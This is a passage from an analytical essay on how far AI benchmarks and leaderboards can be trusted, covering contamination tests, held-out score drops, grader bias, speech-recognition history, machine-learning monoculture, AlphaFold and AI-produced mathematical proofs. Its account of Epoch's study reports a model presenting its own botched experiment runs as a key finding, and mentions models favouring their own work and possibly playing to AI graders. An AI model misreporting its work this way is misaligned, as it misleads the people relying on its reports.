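- **Search the training data.** Developers look for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This misses questions that someone has paraphrased or translated, and outsiders usually cannot see the data.
- **Shuffle the questions.** If a model never saw the test file, the published order of the questions should be no more probable to it than a random order. A tester can compare the published order with 99 shuffles. If it gets the highest probability of all 100, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 100. Yonatan Oren and colleagues developed this kind of test in 2023, but it detects only files that entered the training data more or less whole.
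- **Change the questions.** A tester gives the people in a word problem new names and the quantities new values. Someone who can do the mathematics should do about as well as before. Bansal and Maini cite several studies of GSM8K in which models did significantly worse.

Testers who know which questions a model has seen can drop them and recalculate the score. They can also write new questions after the model's training has ended, or keep the test secret. Even then, as with ARC-AGI, a model that has practiced on similar material still has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues tried to even out that advantage.

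That advantage can be large. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons on a test made from Arena prompts. The version with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, but it was little better on other tasks. Not every company had the same access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9 percent between them.

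Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, has compared scores on the public version of GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, with scores on its own held-out extension:

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
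| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

The model in last place on the public tasks came first on the held-out ones. Harder tasks alone would have lowered every score, but would have been less likely to reverse the order like this. The reversal could come from practice on the public tasks, or from a difference in the kind of work or in the grading, and we can't tell which from the scores. The Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's, offers some independent support for the new order. Opus 4.8 is almost six points ahead of Fable 5 on the public GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent of the Index's projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent.

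People have to trust whoever runs a secret test. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI had OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its private leaderboard. A company that sells training data has an incentive to design tests on which its customers do well. Even an honest company may favour its customers, because the experts who write its training data may also grade its tests and prefer answers like their own.

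Bansal and Maini simulated this with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the role of the experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7 percent of the time, while Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9 percent of the time. Converted to ratings, GPT-4o's judgments put its copy 7 points ahead, and Claude's put the other copy 81 points ahead. Changing the judge was enough to turn a near tie into a clear win. The experiment cannot show which judge was more accurate, and human experts might be less biased.

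### A tie on the index, 17 points apart at work

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any single flawed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it.

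Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

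*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round in October, explains how these percentages are calculated. Each task has a list of requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee, and the score is the share that the model's work meets. A score of 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

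In that round, the index and the hand grades agreed. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent on the hand grades, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives them index scores of 164 and 166. A month later, each company's new model scored eight to ten points higher on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model also improved on Epoch's tasks, but OpenAI's did not.

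One possible reason, Mowshowitz suggests, is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Another is that a single index number doesn't show models' different strengths. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Adding more mathematics to an index can by itself change which model leads.

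Epoch's hand-graded study has its own weaknesses. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. With so few tasks, a 17-point gap in the average could come from two on which one model failed almost completely and the other did nearly everything right. The tasks and standards also come from one research group. And when Fable 5.1 became able to make a basic chart acceptably on most first tries, Epoch removed that task and began partly automating it, so the average leaves out some of what models can already do.

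Other tests of the same two models give different results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, despite the model's weakness in software engineering. At its most expensive setting, Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Mowshowitz notes that one setting lower it ties with its rivals at 62. So it isn't clear that either model is better overall, and a buyer would learn more by grading both on a few of their own tasks.

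### What the rankings got right

Rankings are much more reliable when the models are far apart in quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, then repeated the estimate without any benchmark that showed signs of contamination. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.998. A few swaps among the leaders would barely change that figure, because it mostly reflects the easy comparisons between weak and strong models. But it does mean that contamination did not create the broad order.

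The distances between models were less reliable than their order. Zhu estimated how fast AI was getting cheaper after accounting for buyers' access to better models. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 percent. Leaving out the suspect benchmarks changed that estimate by 0.49 log points a year, even though the models stayed in almost the same order.

Human graders also confirm much of the progress that leaderboards show from one generation to the next. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best AI agent passed on only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. Fable 5 later passed at about six times that rate. That improvement is far too large to come from picking the luckiest of several equal models. People also judged the work against a professional's, so a model could not pass by recognising a multiple-choice question. Even so, a paying client would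 have turned down Fable 5's work on about five projects in six.

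## Does competing on one score shut out other ideas?

A leaderboard ranks only the methods that somebody has developed far enough to enter. If researchers abandon a promising idea because its first version scores badly, the ranking will never show what they lost. Speech recognition is a good field in which to look for such losses because its researchers have competed on much the same score since the 1980s. Some of them were complaining about it by the mid-1990s, long enough ago that we can see what became of the ideas they defended.

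### Pierce's letter and DARPA's contests

Speech research had already suffered a long setback before DARPA's contests began. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), named after John Pierce's hostile letter of 1969, summarises Pierce's scientific argument that people hear much less than they think and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they are constantly guessing the words. Pierce concluded that a machine could not recognise ordinary speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

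Pierce's employer, Bell Labs, stopped its speech research for several years. According to Koch and Peterson, the letter largely ended interest in funding computer research on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last attempt between 1972 and 1975. In *Show What You Know*, Hermansky and Morgan (2003) blamed Pierce's standing and senior position for much of the damage, although they thought many of his criticisms were valid. So a line of research can lose its funding even when researchers aren't competing on a shared score.

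In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with only a small budget for speech, proposed giving the grant to whichever team transcribed new recordings most accurately. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a program based on hand-written rules from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from BBN Technologies. The statistical program won narrowly, possibly by luck. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical program beat the rule-based one decisively.

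BBN's program used a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a "b" sound. Each state has some probability of producing each kind of sound and some probability of leading to each other state. The program learns these probabilities from transcribed recordings, then looks for the words that best explain a new recording. If a sound fits "pat" better than "bat" by three to two, but the preceding words make "bat" five times as likely as "pat", the program chooses "bat" by ten to three.

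Such models had existed since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Computers had also been too slow, and recordings too scarce, to train the models well. The contest helped this unfashionable idea because the judges scored entries by counting words, whatever the method's reputation.

### The case for more errors

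By the mid-1990s the hidden Markov model was the established method in speech recognition. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that researchers had to be allowed to raise error rates for a while, as Bourlard (1995) had argued at a conference. Researchers had tuned the leading programs for years, so almost any sufficiently new method would do worse at first, and a field that accepted only lower error rates would suppress innovation.

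Bourlard mentioned successful improvements that at first raised the error rate, in one case to 130 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because researchers add up the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divide by the number of words spoken. A program that gets eight out of ten words wrong and inserts five extra words scores 130 percent.

Hermansky and Morgan later compared the problem to walking in hilly country. Someone who only walks downhill will stop at the bottom of the nearest valley, even if a much deeper one lies over the next ridge. Suppose the established program gets 30 percent of words wrong, and further tuning could bring this down to 25. A new design starts at 40 percent but could reach 15 after five years of work. A team that has to report an improvement every year will never start on the new design.

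They also thought researchers were throwing away half of what they learned. In a typical collection of speech papers, the hypothesis was almost always that "the performance of the system improves", and when it turned out to be false, hardly anyone published the result. As reviewers and editors, Hermansky and Morgan had rarely received such papers, so they suspected that researchers were censoring themselves. They wanted researchers to push their programs until the programs failed and report where that happened.

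Speech recognition certainly had room to improve. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. But the critics weren't neutral. Hermansky and Morgan admitted that the 1996 paper focused largely on methods they were proposing themselves.

### What the neural networks' delay proves

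One of those methods combined the hidden Markov model with a neural network. In the usual programs, sets of bell curves described the sounds each hidden state tended to produce. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, used a fairly simple neural network instead. The network estimated which speech sound each short slice of a recording contained, and the rest of the model worked out the most probable sequence.

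Researchers had been building such hybrids since the late 1980s, but the bell curves remained standard for another two decades. In 2009 a group from the University of Toronto presented a hybrid with a deep network, one with many layers. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues reported in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks did significantly better than both shallow networks and bell curves on large-vocabulary tasks. By 2014 nearly all the leading systems used deep networks, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* by Maas, Qi and colleagues.

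The networks won on the measure the critics had complained about. Yu and Zweig (2018) describe a Microsoft system with an error rate of 5.8 percent on conversations between strangers, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019) found that the hybrid design still made 15 percent fewer errors than a newer neural design on clear recordings and 40 percent fewer on more difficult ones.

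This history shows that error rates in the mid-1990s were a poor guide to which method would eventually do best, but it is much weaker evidence that the contests caused the delay. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to depth, because each added layer made the network less sensitive to small changes in the sound. Large deep networks needed far more computing power than researchers had in 1996, so it might have made little difference if researchers had been more patient with high error rates.

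DARPA hadn't excluded the critics, either. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues described their hybrid in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, published in the proceedings of a DARPA program on transcribing broadcast news. Hidden Markov models had taken about as long to be adopted as neural networks did, at a time when there were no DARPA contests that could have caused the delay.

Still, more people might have worked on neural networks if results with higher error rates had been easier to publish, and they might have found ways to train deep ones sooner. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005), in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*, complained that programs still analysed sound in essentially the same way as decades earlier. Nobody can say how many years, if any, more tolerance for higher error rates would have saved. People also easily remember the neglected idea that eventually succeeded and forget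 the others. Bourlard's 1995 list of neglected topics also included methods modelled on human perception, and the success of neural networks does not vindicate the whole list.

Winning did not give Bourlard the understanding he wanted either. In his talk *Evolution of Neural Network Architectures for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard (2018) said that researchers still lacked a basic understanding of the problem and relied on "ignorance-based" models.

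### Did machine learning narrow?

Koch and Peterson think something similar happened to AI as a whole. They call the result a monoculture, a field in which one method and one measure of success crowd out the others. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, using keywords to estimate how many papers on each of five approaches appeared over time. Work on deep learning began growing rapidly in 2013, just after AlexNet's win, while work on the other approaches stagnated.

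Koch and Peterson explain in a footnote that "stagnated" means the number of papers on the older methods stayed roughly constant, which they count as a decline because the field was growing so fast. Suppose five methods have 100 papers a year each. If one grows to 1,000 and the rest stay at 100, each of the others falls from 20 percent of the total to 7 percent, although nobody has stopped working on it. Most of the newcomers chose deep learning, and we can't tell from the figures what they would have worked on otherwise.

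Koch and Peterson's explanation is close to Bourlard's. When a result counts as important only if it beats the top score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method. A student who adds one component to the best network may have a publishable improvement within months, but one who starts from a different kind of method may spend years matching its score.

Researchers also changed what they reported. Early machine learning papers often included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. The graph could show that a program learned from unusually few examples, even if another program was more accurate with more data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs, so this kind of success is now harder to see.

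Researchers have also concentrated on fewer datasets. Koch and three colleagues studied this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), which Koch explained in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They looked at tens of thousands of papers from about 130 research communities, each working on one task, such as recognising faces. Since 2015 these communities had relied on fewer and fewer datasets and often preferred ones made for some other task. Datasets from about a dozen of some 400 institutions accounted for at least half of all use.

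Cost is one reason research concentrates on a few datasets, since a good one can cost millions of dollars. Koch also suspects social pressure, because researchers who know of a more suitable dataset may still need results on the famous one for anyone to take their paper seriously. But he stressed that the study did not test whether the concentration distorted anything. For photographs, at least, it may not have favoured the wrong networks, since nine well-known designs ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on the very different ImageNot.

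### Those who stayed and those who moved

If one method had shut out the rest, the impact of researchers who kept to their earlier work should have fallen. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, they used a language model to score from 0 to 100 how closely a researcher's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones. They measured impact as the work's citation percentile among papers from the same conference and year.

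After 2013, researchers who scored ten points higher on similarity published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This gap was close to zero until 2015 and had grown to about 2.8 points by 2022. Only about a fifth of it came from their topics going out of fashion.

This is a mild punishment, since people who stayed close to their old work still published at the leading conferences, and published more than those who moved. The number of researchers in the analysis fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, but a group chosen for having published before 2013 was bound to shrink. Those who left had tended to be less productive, and keeping to one line of work did not predict who would leave.

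The study's measure of persistence also doesn't quite match loyalty to old methods, because a researcher who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and carried on would count as persistent, while someone who used a neural network on an old problem would count as having moved. Bao and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause. When they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar earlier careers, the difference in citations was no longer statistically significant.

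### Scores, chips or money?

The main difficulty for Koch and Peterson's explanation is that competing on one score was not enough to produce a monoculture. By their own account, AI researchers competed on accuracy for 25 years before deep learning took over, and for most of that time they worked on a wide variety of methods. Decision trees were popular in the early 1990s, then support vector machines, then Bayesian models.

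Several other things changed shortly before 2013. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips, made for video games, could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Online labour markets made it possible to label over a million pictures. Other methods could not make as much use of the chips or the labelled pictures. Companies then entered the field, with data, computers and a commercial reason to want accurate programs. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

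Contest wins alone had not persuaded people. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the 16 months before AlexNet's victory, but those wins had far less effect. They think AlexNet mattered more because ImageNet was so large, which convinced researchers that more data and computing power would bring progress in general.

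On their account, the success of deep learning also changed how researchers compared methods. Suppose method A is right 80 percent of the time after a thousand training examples and 85 percent after a million, while method B is right 60 percent of the time after a thousand and 95 percent after a million. A contest with a small dataset will favour A, and one with a large dataset will favour B. After 2012 researchers increasingly held contests with large datasets, and methods like B came to look better overall.

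Two neglected ideas from neuroscience help to separate the effect of scoring from that of hardware. In a *spiking network*, the artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, as real ones do, which saves a lot of energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, say that the idea dates from the 1990s but never caught on, largely because ordinary computer hardware is poorly suited to it. Changing the scoring rule would not have removed that obstacle. Real neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs up. Researchers could often copy this by changing a single line of code, so hardware cannot explain why so few of them do. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the field pursues whatever works best and gives no credit for resemblance to the brain.

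The chips, data and money probably explain why neural networks won, and the score helps explain why winning on accuracy was enough. If contests had also rewarded low electricity use or learning from few examples, the older methods would have had more to offer. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, says that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. That fits the evidence better than treating either as the sole cause. But companies selling products would have wanted accuracy even without leaderboards, and Koch and Peterson have no comparable field that got the same chips and money but didn't use benchmarks.

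Some new ideas still emerged while the field competed on one score. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, a network that can relate any word in a passage to any other. It was a large change in design, though still within deep learning, and it later replaced the previous leaders in language and many other areas. According to Koch and Peterson, essentially no other major change in network design followed before 2021.

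### What the narrowing bought

Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with the field's fastest progress, because researchers could see at once whether a new method was better instead of waiting years for reviewers or theorists to agree. They even suggest that work on commercial tasks has brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI than free exploration did. They think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than ordinary science, and they do not conclude that AI should have avoided becoming one.

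The risk is that everyone has committed to the same method. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, said that the gains from making models bigger had been shrinking for years, and that "at some point we will have to explore new things." Leading models have since improved greatly on his tests, so the method has kept working for longer than his remark might have suggested. If it stops producing gains, researchers will not have to start from nothing, because millions of data scientists and academics still use older methods, often for problems where training a deep network would be impractical.

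## Is a correct answer without an explanation enough?

Deep networks have also solved problems that other sciences had worked on for decades. In 2020 one predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them, and in 2026 language models began to settle famous open questions in mathematics. The answers are correct, but people in both fields disagree about whether correct answers are enough without an explanation.

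### What the protein contest asked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (2012), Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum separated three questions that people often treat as one: what shape a given sequence of amino acids folds into, what steps allow it to fold so fast, and why the physical forces between its parts make it settle into that shape.

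The biologist Cyrus Levinthal showed in the 1960s why the steps of protein folding are puzzling. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Many proteins fold in under a second, so folding cannot be a random search.

The CASP contest tests only how well teams predict a protein's final shape. Every two years, its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Competitors cannot train on the answers because they are unpublished, whereas developers can train on the answers to many language-model benchmarks.

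To score a prediction, the assessors lay it over the measured shape as closely as possible. They calculate the share of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four shares. If the shares are 60, 80, 92 and 100 percent, the prediction scores 83. Measurements contain errors too, so the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory work.

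In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. John Moult, who helped found CASP, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved."

This is a fair answer to the question CASP's organisers had asked since 1994. The contest tested that same question, so winning it didn't replace anything they had set out to learn. But many biologists had hoped that predicting a protein's shape would also teach them how it folds.

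### What AlphaFold left open

AlphaFold relies on evidence that plays no part in the physical folding of a protein. It compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, often from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together across these sequences, they probably touch in the folded shape, since a change in only one would spoil the fit. AlphaFold can therefore predict the final shape without modelling how the chain folds.

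In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether AlphaFold 2 and several other programs had also learned the steps by which proteins fold. They compared the partial shapes each program produces before its final prediction with laboratory evidence about folding. The partial shapes contained some information about how a protein folds, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. They were also unrelated to measured folding speeds.

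AlphaFold may have learned something about why proteins take their shapes. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that it could rank proposed shapes accurately even without related sequences. They inferred that the network had learned to approximate a shape's energy, since proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. If so, the network contains part of the explanation, but as millions of numbers that nobody can read as a theory.

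Research on the physics of folding has continued, and some of it has benefited from AlphaFold's predictions. In 2025 Sarah Lewis, Frank Noé and colleagues published BioEmu, a Microsoft network that generates the range of shapes a protein moves between and estimates how stable the folded shape is. They trained it first on structures AlphaFold had predicted, then on simulations of moving proteins and laboratory measurements of stability. BioEmu doesn't show the order in which a chain passes through its shapes, so researchers can learn little from it about the steps of folding. One successful project also isn't enough to show whether the field grew or shrank after 2020.

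Prediction appears to be crowding out explanation in science more broadly. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers published since 1990 for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They sorted the techniques into those suited to prediction and those suited to inference, meaning working out the mechanism behind a result. In the health and social sciences, predictive techniques are displacing inferential ones. Deep learning drove this shift from 2015 to 2021, and since 2022 researchers have also come to rely on commercial models whose data they cannot inspect.

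The study sorts work by technique, which is only a crude guide to its purpose. A hospital can use logistic regression, which the study counts as inference, only to predict who will fall ill, and a biologist can use a deep network to test an explanation. The study also doesn't show whether biologists stopped asking how proteins fold.

One reason to look for an explanation even when the answer is correct is that explanations apply to more cases than predictions do. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of gravity, which works the same way on the Earth's surface as it does on the Moon's orbit. Deep learning has few theories that apply so far beyond the cases they were developed from. In diseases where proteins misfold, a doctor who knows only the protein's correct final shape still doesn't know where the folding went wrong.

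### Thurston and the field he emptied

Mathematics can have this problem too, even though a proof consists of reasons. A proof can convince people that a theorem is true without helping them see why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. The American mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that few of them doubted the theorem, but they wanted a proof people could understand.

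Thurston proposed that progress in mathematics is how much better people can think about it. He thought mathematicians misdescribed their work when they said that they start from axioms and produce theorems, and that progress is the number of important theorems they have proved. He listed seven ways to understand the derivative of a function, including as a slope, as a speed, and as what the function looks like under an ever stronger microscope. A formal definition captures only one of these, and someone who knows several can solve problems that someone who knows only the definition cannot.

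Thurston also blamed the way mathematicians hand out credit. Most of it goes to whoever first proves a theorem, although that person depends on others who explain ideas, ask good questions and pass on techniques. He compared this to judging footballers only by the goals they score.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston did not think the subject was exhausted, and interesting questions remained when he wrote the essay. He thought people had left partly because his papers were too hard for newcomers to learn from. He also thought they wanted understanding and credit of their own, but he had given them only answers.

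When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining. He sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Even so, readers told him their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. The subject flourished, which fits his argument, but two fields that differed in many other ways are too few to prove it.

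Thurston had a personal stake in this debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget what prompted his essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, and he never fully published the proof in question. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn accepted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but they thought he had steered the discussion away from the need for reliable proofs in the written record. If only a few experts know an idea, nobody else can check it, and it can be lost when they die.

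### Seven hundred papers in a day

Computers can now supply reliable proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

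About 45 percent of the manuscripts, including none of the three withdrawn, came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The code doesn't exclude zero, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. So even someone who only wants to know what is true has to rely on some human understanding.

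In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reported that people had not yet had time to work out how it succeeds. Reading it at 50 lines a minute for eight hours a day would take almost two years. As with the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have a proof without an explanation, but this result is far more important.

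Some mathematicians described the releases much as Thurston's colleagues had described his work on foliations, but they did not mean it as a compliment. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." It also quotes the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, who felt both exhilaration and "enormous grief".

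Younger mathematicians have more to lose. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents replied before OpenAI's October release.

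This could be the start of an evacuation like the one Thurston described, but the survey is weak evidence of it. People chose whether to respond, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to. The organisers themselves call it an informal temperature check. Respondents also reported only their intentions, and they had several reasons to worry. Some feared that universities would buy computing time instead of hiring postdocs, which would hurt them even if every AI proof were clear.

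### A test of the author's understanding

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules. Its *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk.

For STOC 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, and the organisers post them publicly under the authors' names. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers need not watch the video, but under the *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

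The limit did not keep the numbers down, since STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. The video is a more interesting experiment because authors must show some understanding to get credit, though this is only a minimum. The committee still judges mainly the paper, so an author would get no credit for an excellent explanation of somebody else's theorem.

### Will explanations follow?

The case for accepting correct results without an explanation is that mathematicians had spent 167 years asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and now they know. Anyone who wants to understand it is also better off, because they have a complete argument to analyze and simplify. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "The beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results produced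 by AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that people should protect their ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

On the other hand, people may never write the explanations if nobody rewards them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, just as he was leaving the profession. He hoped a younger colleague would write up the proof, but he thinks he "killed the incentive" to do so because he already had the credit. OpenAI's release may have removed the same incentive for hundreds of problems at once.

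Bessis's colleagues, however, could still earn credit by proving other theorems. If AI can prove most of the theorems within reach, mathematicians may have to earn credit mainly by explaining them. One respondent to the survey thought the human role was "shifting to be just explaining" and expected teaching to offer better job security.

Whether that happens depends on who hires and funds mathematicians. Andrew Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, wants the profession to redefine itself around human understanding and change how it gives credit. (He is a doctoral student in Bonn, not the computer scientist who promoted graphics chips.) Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, thinks that even with superhuman AI, understanding could stall if universities don't adapt, but expects them to avoid this. Both sides could be right about different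 institutions, because a correct proof makes an explanation easier to find, but a department that counts only new theorems gives mathematicians no reason to look for one.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experts in computer-checked proof, support putting all of mathematics into code. They think doing this carefully could greatly expand what people can explore, but they fear that rushing it would do lasting damage.

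### What would settle it

OpenAI's model solved or advanced fewer than a tenth of the problems it received. If OpenAI published the full list, researchers could make an unusually good comparison between topics where the model solved the central problems and similar topics where it tried and failed. If people tend to explain results once they have them, the solved topics should soon have shorter proofs, more lecture courses, and new theorems by people who use the model's ideas. If people neglect explanation because it earns too little credit once a problem is solved, students should leave the solved topics faster, and later papers should cite the results without discussing how the proofs work. The comparison would be imperfect because the solved problems were probably easier or less fashionable to begin with.

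The same approach would work for proteins. Researchers could count papers on the steps of folding before and after 2020 and compare them with papers on a neighbouring topic where prediction improved less. They would need to look at both the number of papers and the shares, as with Koch and Peterson's figures for machine learning.

People can also test whether anyone understands the proofs, which counting papers would not show. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026) describes studying programmers in the 1980s by recording them thinking aloud as they modified software. In a similar experiment, researchers could give mathematicians an AI proof, change one assumption in the theorem, and ask which parts of the argument still hold. Someone who understood the proof should know where to look, without having to start again like someone who had only checked the steps.

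## Are interpretability benchmarks measuring understanding?

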